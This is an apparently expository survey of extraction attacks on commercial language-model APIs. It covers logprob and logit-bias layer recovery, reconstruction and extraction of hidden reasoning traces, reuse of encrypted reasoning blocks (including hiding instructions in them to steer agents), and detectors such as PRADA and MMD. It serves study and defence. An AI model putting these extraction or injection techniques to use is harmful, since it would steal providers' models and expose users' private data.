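| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

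OpenAI confirmed all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, the recovered weights matched the real ones with typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007, again after choosing the best G. According to the paper's text, both attacks worked on all five models, but its results table marks the full-layer attack as not carried out on the other three, to protect their weights. The evidence for recovering a whole production layer therefore comes from two small models that OpenAI has since retired.

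Despite its low price, the attack also requires many queries. According to the paper, recovering the layer takes under 20 million queries for ada and under 40 million for babbage. At 100 requests a second, 20 million would take more than two days, so a rate limit might stop an attacker who could easily afford the bill.

The researchers later worked out from their saved data which of two common normalisation methods ada and babbage used. They couldn't try this on the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted the data for those models for security.

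### A second measurement without the answer

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the same weakness but had no confirmation from OpenAI. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, at an estimated cost of under $1,000. Identical requests sometimes returned slightly different probabilities, so they had to work out which version of an output each reply belonged to. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

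They guessed that the true width was 4,096, partly because corrupted outputs could only have raised the count, and about 500 of them would have been enough to explain the difference. They also noted that widths are traditionally powers of two, but this reason is weak, since OpenAI confirmed a width of 1,536 for babbage-002, and GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600. They suggested that the model used about seven billion parameters at a time, because most known models of that width do. The exact width and the parameter count are informed guesses, since the raw measurement supports only a width of at most about 4,650.

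### How much harm it does

Neither group recovered any other layer, or anything an attacker could run as a language model. For LLaMA 7B, W contains about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the model, and an attacker would still not know the 16.8 million numbers in G. When researchers copied logistic regressions by solving equations in 2016, they got the whole model because it had only one layer. A language model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, and a single nonlinear step is enough to break this method. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a blog post with the same title as the researchers' paper, says that a direct extension to the whole model is probably impossible. An attacker who wants a working imitation can instead train a surrogate on the text of the replies, without needing probabilities.

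The two groups disagreed about what providers should do. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning the layer, but they treated the attack as a vulnerability. Nobody had previously extracted any precise information from a deployed transformer, and they thought the recovered layer might improve other attacks. Finlayson and colleagues called the leak a feature that providers might choose to keep. They argued that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model, and that customers could use the outputs to check which model they were paying for.

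The check works because each model's logits lie in a distinct small subspace, which acts as a signature. In a test on successive versions of a small open model, Pythia 70M, an output fitted the subspace of the version that produced it and none of the others. If a service's outputs change but its subspace does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, unless the company had retrained it slightly to avoid detection. A provider could also disguise its model's width. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small as a possible defence, adding artificial dimensions so that it appeared to be 1,024 wide, and this would presumably fool an honest auditor too.

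Finlayson and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the subspace needs only as many token probabilities as the model's width to calculate all the others. They estimate that this cuts the number of requests for one full output from at least 20,000 to 800. They point out that copying a model from its outputs was already a known threat. A large enough reduction in requests can make such a threat practical, but this one probably doesn't, since 800 requests still yield the probabilities for just one token, while a single ordinary request returns a whole reply. The direct harm from the 2024 attacks therefore looks small. The argument for closing the gap depends mainly on further attacks that the leaked information might make possible, and neither group demonstrated one that extracted more of the model.

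### What providers changed

Google and OpenAI both fixed the vulnerability, at least partly. According to the blog post, the researchers had the idea for the attack in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They notified the affected providers in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024.

OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log probabilities it returned. This blocked the cheapest attacks but not the slower one that uses only logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues thought removing logit bias would be a more effective defence, because they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. However, customers also use logit bias for legitimate purposes. According to the blog post, providers such as Anthropic, which had never offered logit bias, were not vulnerable.

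By November 2026, many of the newest models did not return token probabilities at all.

| Service | Token probabilities |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Google: Gemini 3 series | No longer returned |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 series | Conflicting reports from users |
| Anthropic: interface compatible with OpenAI's | Requests for them ignored |

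The OpenAI rows follow from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none". Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log probabilities and logit bias as ignored.

The evidence for Google is weaker because it comes from the company's developer forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log probabilities while the newer models did not. A reply called this intended behaviour for all "3.X models". In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user wrote that the feature had stopped working on 2.5 as well. Neither OpenAI's guide nor the forum reply gives a reason for the restrictions, so they may be unrelated to the 2024 attacks.

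### Testing fields and controls together

A tester who examined each output field separately would probably have missed the 2024 attack, which combined log probabilities with logit bias. Five log probabilities look harmless on their own, and logit bias is a setting in the request rather than an output. OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining log probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt in the reply, which had shown them log probabilities for every token of the prompt.

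A test should therefore try each field that returns numbers with each control that can change those numbers. A tester can begin with these pairs, because trying every combination of options soon becomes impractical. Ten on/off options have 1,024 possible combinations but only 45 pairs.

Log probabilities can still leak information about a model when an API blocks their use with logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 log probabilities from a single request, without logit bias, to identify the number format in which a model produced its logits. They searched for a shared shift that would turn all 20 back into numbers the format can represent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. This is a much smaller leak than a layer of weights.

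The tester also has to send real requests, because a service may not behave as its documentation suggests. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tried the same settings on four models. All four returned the log probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but the other three returned a server error when he asked for two or more. Another user later found that GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. A tester who saw only the error might have concluded that OpenAI had stopped providing log probabilities.

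Even a careful result can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Changelog* has 19 entries for October 2026, including a new interface for getting structured answers from GPT-6 Luna. Testers should record the model version, date and settings for each result. They should repeat the relevant tests whenever a provider adds a model, output field or request control, or lifts a restriction on combining them.

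## Recovering hidden reasoning, 2025 and 2026

A language model trained on another model's output learns by predicting that output one token at a time. A final answer with a short explanation may provide only a few hundred tokens and leaves out most of the reasoning. The full reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens and shows how the original model broke the problem down, which methods it tried and how it checked the result.

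In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much a model gains from training on another model's reasoning traces as well as its answers. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose traces anyone can read, and trained a small public model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on R1's answers alone and, separately, on its traces and answers together. On JEEBench, a set of difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics questions, the small model scored 28.3% before any training, 21.6% after training on answers alone and 43.7% after training on both.

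Providers therefore have a commercial reason to hide their models' traces. They also have security reasons, since a trace may repeat a customer's private data or discuss harmful material that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now return the encrypted block and at most a readable summary. Because customers keep the block, the provider doesn't have to store the reasoning. The encryption also lets the provider detect and reject altered blocks.

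### Real traces, imitations and substitutes

An attacker might obtain the actual trace, get the model to write visible reasoning that resembles it, or have a different model invent reasoning that leads to the same answer. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) similarly distinguishes exposing an existing trace from reconstructing a useful one afterwards.

All of these texts can serve as training material, so a test has to measure usefulness and authenticity separately. A trace is useful if a model trained on it gets better at solving problems, and authentic if it matches the victim model's original text. This distinction resembles the one between capability and fidelity.

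### Reconstructing traces from answers and summaries

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment used GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model that hides its traces. They sent it 10,000 questions from a public collection, for $173, and kept its answers and reasoning summaries. They had trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's real traces for 10,000 other questions. This reconstruction model then wrote a long trace to fit each GPT-5.4 mini question, summary and answer. The researchers call R1 a surrogate, but it is a stand-in in the sense used earlier, because it was not trained on GPT-5.4 mini's outputs.

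The attacker trains a surrogate model, called the student in papers on this subject, on the finished traces. The researchers tested two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on JEEBench and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
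| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Reconstructed traces, R1 as stand-in | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |
| Reconstructed traces, weak stand-in | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
| The weak stand-in's own traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |

The best-known result is that Qwen scored 76.0% on MATH500 after training on reconstructed traces, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. But training on answers alone had lowered Qwen's score, so training on reconstructed traces improved on the original model by only 4.8 points. It beat training on R1's own traces, which requires no queries to GPT-5.4 mini, by 3.8 points. Chance could plausibly produce gaps of this size on a 500-question test. Llama did better with R1's own traces on both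 tests.

In an even closer control, which the researchers ran for a different purpose, they treated R1 as the victim and reconstructed traces from its answers and summaries. With those traces, Qwen scored 74.4% on MATH500 and 37.1% on JEEBench, and Llama scored 59.2% and 26.1%. Qwen scored higher when GPT-5.4 mini was the victim, mainly on JEEBench, but Llama scored lower on both tests.

This makes sense, because R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so an attacker who can read R1's traces gains little by imitating GPT-5.4 mini. The results with the weak stand-in, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, are more informative. The stand-in scores 32.6% on JEEBench, compared with 85.1% for GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen reached 31.6% when trained on reconstructed traces but only 19.7% when trained on the stand-in's own. GPT-5.4 mini's outputs probably account for much of that gap, though training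 on the reconstructed traces raised Qwen's score by only 3.3 points.

With R1 as the stand-in, Qwen's score on MATH500 rose from 67.0% after 5,000 queries, which was below the untouched model's score, to 80.8% after 15,000. A fair comparison with the 15,000-query result would also need a student trained on 15,000 of R1's own traces. Neither student improved on a third test, which covered programming.

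Zhang and colleagues could check whether reconstructed traces matched the real ones only with R1 as the victim. With the weak stand-in, the reconstructed traces averaged 81% of the length of the real ones and scored 52.8 out of 100 for word overlap. Even an untrained reconstruction model scored 35.4, because any two attempts at a problem will share many words. The researchers accept that they can't tell whether their GPT-5.4 mini traces match the real ones, and say this doesn't matter as long as the student improves. They are right if the question is whether hiding traces prevents imitation, but their student scores are not evidence of what GPT-5.4 mini's hidden traces contain.

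### Invented traces can teach better than real ones

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, warn that a higher student score does not show that the original reasoning was recovered. Their results support this warning. They reconstructed traces from the final answers of four model families whose real traces they could also read, then trained students on either the reconstructed or the real traces. Students trained on reconstructed traces scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons on mathematics and science tests. With DeepSeek's answers, a student scored 33.2% on MATH500 after training on reconstructed traces and 23.0% after training on real ones.

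Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar effect with R1 and offer a likely reason. Real traces contain dead ends and reversals, while a reconstruction model already has the answer and can produce reasoning that leads directly to it. An unusually high student score is therefore not evidence that a trace is authentic.

The absolute scores should be read with some caution. Before training, Shen and colleagues' student model scored 3.5% on GPQA and 0.2% on OpenBookQA. Both are normally four-option multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 25%. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, so part of its later improvement probably came from learning to give one.

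In a separate test, Shen and colleagues measured how closely reconstructed traces resemble real ones. They took two models' answers to the same problem, both with the same result, and reconstructed a trace from each. A judging model then picked the reconstruction that was closer to the real trace of one of the two models. If the answers contained no information about how each model reasons, the judge would pick the reconstruction from that model's own answer half the time. It did so 57% to 65% of the time, counting ties as half, and about 61% of the time for a family of models that the reconstruction model had never trained on. A second judging model also picked the matching reconstruction more often, but by a smaller margin, and the two judges agreed on only 70% of comparisons. A final answer therefore carries some information about a model's reasoning, or at least its writing style, but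 far too little to recover a transcript.

### Comparing exposed text with the real trace

A model asked to show its reasoning may copy its hidden trace or write a plausible explanation that has little to do with that trace. In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) built a test to tell these apart. They used prompts that encourage a model to reason in its visible reply, and ran them on open models so they could also record the hidden trace.

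For each question, they compared the hidden trace the model writes when asked normally, the hidden trace it writes under attack, and the reasoning it exposes to the user under attack. The hidden trace under attack is needed because the attack might change how the model reasons. The exposed text could then faithfully copy reasoning that the model would never have produced for an ordinary customer.

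The researchers judged each attack on four criteria:

- whether the reply could be split into reasoning and an answer;
- whether the exposed text matched the hidden trace under attack;
- whether the attack left the model's normal reasoning and answers intact;
- whether a student learned from the exposed text.

They measured overlap with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

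| Victim | Exposed text and hidden trace under attack | Hidden traces, normal and under attack | Exposed text and normal hidden trace | Answers that matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, simple request | 0.141 | 0.397 | 0.169 | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.337 | 0.322 | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.621 | 0.208 | 0.158 | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.188 | 0.248 | 0.088 | 39.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.618 | 0.421 | 0.355 | 15.8% |

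With Qwen3-14B, the attack raised the overlap between exposed and hidden reasoning from 0.141 to 0.618, exposing a good deal of the model's hidden trace. Qwen3.6-27B had almost the same score, but its hidden reasoning under attack no longer closely resembled its normal reasoning. A tester who only compared the exposed text with the hidden trace from the same run would have rated the two attacks about equally successful.

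Qwen3-14B's exposed text has a word overlap of 0.322 with its normal trace. A model that answers the same question twice will word its reasoning differently, so the best baseline would be the overlap between two normal runs. The nearest figure in the table is 0.397, the overlap between a normal run and one in which the researchers simply asked the model to repeat its reasoning, and 0.322 is fairly high by that standard. Word overlap is a crude measure, though, since two traces can share most of their words and differ at the step that matters. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that exposed text may only approximate the reasoning inside the model.

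Their student results repeat the earlier pattern. A Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student scored 72.4% on MATH500 after training on Qwen3-14B's exposed text and 70.3% after training on its real traces, but training on the real traces gave a much higher score on JEEBench's mathematics questions, 48.5% against 33.5%. The researchers used scores on the test questions themselves to choose which saved version of each student to report, which tends to inflate every trained student's score relative to the untrained student's.

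The full comparison requires the hidden trace, so nobody can run it on a commercial model without the provider's help. Lu and colleagues did not try to expose commercial traces, citing the providers' terms of use.

### Reusing encrypted blocks

The encrypted blocks contain the real trace. In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green tested their encryption and published the results in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's services rejected any block he had altered, but they accepted unaltered blocks in a different conversation, and even from a different customer's account. This suggested that each provider used a single key for all its customers. According to Green, the providers did not acknowledge any security implications.

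In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reused reasoning blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outside their original context and obtained readable text that appeared to be the hidden reasoning. They needed only ordinary customer access. They also showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a block to influence an AI agent without leaving anything suspicious in the visible conversation.

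The researchers told the providers before publishing, and afterwards could not repeat the attacks. According to Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA*, an Italian news report, Panfilov said some traces could still be extracted and that removing the risk completely would require structural changes to the APIs. Anthropic said it was working on short-term measures, and that the researchers had not recovered its encryption keys, entered its infrastructure or taken personal data from its systems.

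Raymond (2026) points out in the Japanese news article *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意* that the study did not show that anyone could build a model as good as the victim model from the recovered traces.

### What a matching token count proves

Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to check their recovered text against, so they compared its length in tokens with the reasoning token count the provider reported. They gave each victim model 120 programming problems, and the two counts were close for most problems on every model.

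This is good evidence that they had recovered more than a summary, since GPT-5.4 mini's summaries, for example, are typically about a quarter as long as its traces. It is also some evidence that the text was not invented, because invented text would have to be the right length for one problem after another.

But a token count does not show which tokens a trace contains. A real trace containing "x = 17" and a recovered one containing "x = 71" would probably have the same count, and a close paraphrase may also be about as long as the original. The correlation between real and recovered token counts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any model reasons at greater length on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues' reconstructed traces came within about a fifth of the real average length but had only moderate word overlap with the originals. The close agreement in length on individual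 problems does support Panfilov and colleagues' result, but they say they cannot completely verify the text without the originals.

In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked text from five proprietary models against reported lengths and the available summaries. If a tester has used length to choose among several attempts, length is no longer independent evidence, because the chosen text will fit whether or not it is authentic.

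A summary is an imperfect check too. In one example from Panfilov and colleagues, the summary described a model working methodically through a geometry problem, while the recovered text began with the model recognising the problem and recalling its answer. They conclude that the summary was unfaithful. That may well be true, but the conclusion assumes that the recovered text is authentic, so a tester cannot also use the summary to show that the text is authentic.

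A tester could check this better by planting random codes, as can be done with a system prompt. The tester would ask the victim model to use several codes at different points in its reasoning, keep those codes out of everything else sent during the recovery, and then look for them in the recovered text. Each code verifies only a small part of the trace, but together they could show whether whole stretches were missing. A provider could run an even better check by comparing the recovered text with the original.

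### Private data in published sessions

Developers often publish records of their sessions with AI agents, including encrypted blocks that they cannot read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered text from 315,320 blocks. They then used a language model to flag private information.

| | Examined | With at least one private item | Share |
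| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks | 315,320 | 1,028 | 0.3% |
| Sessions | 6,708 | 328 | 4.9% |

The share of sessions is much higher because the average session had 47 blocks, and a leak in any of them was enough to count the whole session. Some of the private details belonged to fictional people in benchmark tests. But the sessions of real users yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 30 personal email addresses, among other things.

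Researchers recovered 704 distinct private items from the hidden reasoning in real users' conversations, and 640 of them also appeared in the visible conversation. If the researchers recovered the text without supplying the conversation, these matches are evidence that it is authentic, because no model could guess a long API key.

The other 64 items appeared only in the recovered reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that users had deleted them from the visible text before publishing, or that the model had drawn them from its memory of earlier sessions. The model might also have invented a few, because nothing in the conversation confirms them. Asking an agent to remove secrets from a conversation can also cause a leak, because the model may first list them in its hidden reasoning.

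The researchers searched only some public sessions and relied on a language model that may have made mistakes, so the 4.9% is not an estimate of how often hidden reasoning contains private data in general. They expect private records to contain more private data, which seems likely, since people are usually more careful with what they publish. They advise anyone sharing sessions that involved private information to delete the reasoning blocks first.

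### Server-side storage and context binding

The most thorough fix Panfilov and colleagues propose is for the provider to keep the trace on its own servers and give the customer only a random identifier, so there would be no encrypted block to copy or publish. The provider would have to tie each identifier to an account, or an attacker could reuse a stolen identifier as he could a stolen block. This requires more storage and a more complicated API, and leaves the provider holding reasoning that may contain customers' private data. Deleting the reasoning after each turn would avoid both the storage and the block, but the model could not consult it later.

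If providers keep using encrypted blocks, they can bind each one to its context. The simplest version adds the customer's account number to the data that the encryption protects. The service then rejects any block whose number does not match the account making the request. This takes very little work and would stop strangers from reading blocks in published sessions, but it would not stop a customer from recovering traces from his own blocks to train a competing model.

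A provider can also bind a block to the model that wrote it, so that it works only with that model. Customers who switch to a cheaper model partway through a task would then lose the earlier reasoning.

Binding a block to its conversation is harder. Panfilov and colleagues propose attaching a tag to each block that depends on the one before it. Leaving out the random values they add for security, the calculation is:

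next tag = H(user, session, H(previous block))

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes at all. In a conversation with blocks A, B and C, C's tag depends on B, so the check will fail if an attacker copies C into a different conversation. It will also fail if an honest customer's software removes B to shorten a long conversation. Customers who branch a conversation in two could have similar trouble.

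The researchers propose relaxing the rule so that the service checks only that the surviving blocks are in the right order. The provider would keep a short code summarising the conversation so that it could verify the remaining blocks after others have been removed. An attacker could still pass the check by replaying an entire conversation in its original order, but needing the whole conversation instead of one block would make large-scale recovery harder.

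None of this protects blocks that people have already published, since those carry no record of their context. The provider can make them unreadable only by retiring the old keys, which also prevents customers from resuming saved sessions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period in which customers can prove they own old sessions and have the provider reissue the blocks.

Even with context binding, a customer may persuade a model to disclose its earlier reasoning within the same conversation. Encryption cannot prevent this, because the model has to read that reasoning to continue. Providers therefore also have to train their models to refuse. An attacker who reconstructs traces from final answers avoids all these measures, because he does not need the encrypted block.

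## Detecting extraction in live traffic, 2019 to 2026

A provider has to return useful answers, but it can watch for customers who are collecting those answers to train a model. Detectors examine many requests together, because most of an attacker's requests could come from an ordinary customer. Researchers usually test a detector on attacks they run themselves, so they know which requests came from the attacker. A company monitoring its own customers rarely knows this for certain, and its figures are much harder to check.

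### PRADA and the distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) based its detector on a regularity in the attacks of the time. Papernot and colleagues' attacker, for example, made new images by changing every pixel of an old one by the same amount. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by 0.1 puts the new image at a distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one, unless some pixels reach the end of the scale. The distances between an ordinary customer's images vary much more.

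PRADA records the distance between each new query and the customer's nearest earlier query with the same label. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and calculates W, a statistic that is close to 1 when the remaining distances follow a bell curve. An attacker's distances cluster around a few values, which lowers W. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a chosen threshold.

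The researchers tested PRADA on classifiers of handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They ran two earlier attacks, one by Tramèr and colleagues and one by Papernot and colleagues, and two of their own, called T-RND and COLOR. The table shows how many queries each attacker made before PRADA raised an alarm.

| | Digits, threshold 0.96 | Traffic signs, threshold 0.87 | Traffic signs, threshold 0.94 |
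| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tramèr | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Papernot | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| T-RND | 130 | missed | 440 |
| COLOR | not tested | 550 | 440 |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker changed tactics. In Papernot's attack, the attacker began with 100 real images of digits, and PRADA detected the attack 20 queries after the attacker started sending altered images.

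To measure false positives, the researchers simulated customers who each sent 6,000 images, and counted every run of 50 queries that set off at least one alarm. They also simulated a self-driving car that photographs each road sign 30 times as it approaches. Because those pictures are unusually similar, they set off many false alarms at the threshold needed to catch T-RND. The 0.1% false positive rate in the table excludes the car's queries.

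An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries to make the distances between his queries look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take three to ten dummies for every real query. They treat this as a minimum because they chose suitable distances without making images to match, and their simple attempts to make such images failed. It is easier for the attacker to divide his queries among several accounts, because PRADA examines each customer separately.

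An attacker can also avoid using altered images. Knockoff Nets sends ordinary photographs, and *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a later defence, found PRADA unsuitable for detecting this attack.

### Comparing batches of traffic

PRADA does even worse on text. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied its original method to language queries in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 51.6% of legitimate users and 49.0% of attackers.

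Their own detector ignores the order of the queries. It uses a small language model to turn each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares a batch of 1,500 incoming queries with batches of past traffic that the provider believes to be legitimate, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within batch A) + (average similarity within batch B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

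Suppose that legitimate queries have an average similarity of 0.60 with one another. Two legitimate batches will score about 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.20 = 0. If an attacker's queries have an average similarity of 0.70 with one another but only 0.55 with legitimate queries, the attacker's batch will score 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.10 = 0.20 against a legitimate batch and stand out even if no single query looks odd.

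The provider sets the threshold by comparing many pairs of legitimate batches and picking a score that 95% of the pairs fall below, so it needs no examples of attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The attack queries came from four published methods, including Model Leeching and Krishna and colleagues' attack on BERT. The normal queries came from public collections of film reviews, news stories, medical questions to chatbots and similar text. The researchers also mixed the two kinds of query, as an attacker might to avoid detection. The table shows the percentage of batches that three of the detectors flagged. The Mahalanobis detector scores queries by their distance from the centre of legitimate traffic, and the PRADA row shows a version the researchers adapted to batches of text.

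| Attacker's share of the batch | None (false positives) | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis caught more of the batches in the 5% column, but it also flagged one legitimate batch in seven. MMD can also catch more batches if more false alarms are acceptable. On five of the pairings, a looser threshold raised its detection rate at 5% from 74.4% to 83.6% and its false positive rate from 0% to 1.6%.

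Dilution works well for attackers because the expected MMD² falls with the square of their share of the batch. In the example above, a batch with 5% attacker queries would score 0.20 × 0.05² = 0.0005. Random variation between small batches easily hides a difference of that size. On the same five pairings, the detector caught 74.4% of such batches when they held 1,500 queries and 1.2% when they held 100.

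The false positive rate would probably be higher than 0.3% in a live service. In each pairing, the legitimate test batches came from the same collection as the reference traffic. When all the normal queries were film reviews, for instance, an attacker who sent text based on Wikipedia stood out. Legitimate traffic to a general-purpose assistant is far more varied. A new customer, such as an insurer sending 1,500 claims in a row, might look as unusual as an attacker, and the tests included no such customer.

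The reference traffic also has to be free of attack queries. In an experiment where attack queries made up 5% of it, the detector flagged 62.7% of legitimate batches but only 0.3% of batches in which 5% of the queries were the attacker's, since those now matched the reference. An attacker who was already active when the provider collected its reference traffic could benefit from this.

Liu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker chose queries that resembled legitimate ones. When the attacker's queries made up 5% of the batch, detection fell from 84% to 70%, but the surrogate's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. The detector still caught every batch in which the attacker's share was 10% or more. The researchers ran this test with one extraction method on one task, and warn that a stronger attacker might match normal traffic more closely without losing as much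 accuracy.

### Harmless requests from coordinated accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a harmless-looking prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many businesses could have sent it, but according to Anthropic, the pattern of a distillation attack becomes clear when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

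Repetitive prompts alone are weak evidence of extraction, because a company that uses a language model to sort customer complaints also sends nearly identical prompts all day. Links between accounts are better evidence. Anthropic reports that one group of accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Detecting these links requires data beyond the text of the queries.

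Attackers can make extraction harder to detect by spreading queries across many accounts. Anthropic describes commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged about 700 exchanges per account, so a detector that waited for 1,500 queries from each account would not have tested an account with average traffic. A detector that pooled traffic from many accounts would have had enough queries, but the attacker's share of them might have been well below 5%.

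### The allegations of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says it was after | Basis for naming the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
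| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might have produced a finished answer, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic also says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

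OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints on February 12. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter to a US House of Representatives committee in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies used networks of unauthorised resellers to get around its controls. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to evade OpenAI's access restrictions.

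Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, which it said aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Computer Weekly's account of that report doesn't name a company behind the campaign.

Neither Anthropic's post nor Computer Weekly's article includes a reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own use of other people's work differed from the accused companies' conduct, and got no answer before publication. Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books. The accusers' own conduct is relevant to whether their complaints are fair, but it doesn't affect whether they are true.

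### Doubts about attribution, scale and effect

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions and that other companies in the industry corroborated some of them. Its post describes the evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Toner (2026) cited the three American companies' documents in testimony to the US Senate in April, and journalists have widely repeated the figures, but neither added evidence.

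The proxy services make it harder to tell who sent a request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case, not involving distillation, in which one account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. If some of the 24,000 accounts worked the same way, people outside the companies may have sent part of the traffic. The February post does not explain how Anthropic separated the companies' requests from the rest.

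The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of what the companies did with the replies. Programmers at an AI company might use Claude to write ordinary software, and their traffic would look much like an attempt to extract coding skills. They would still have broken Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. MiniMax's quick move to the new model suggests extraction, but honest customers often switch quickly too.

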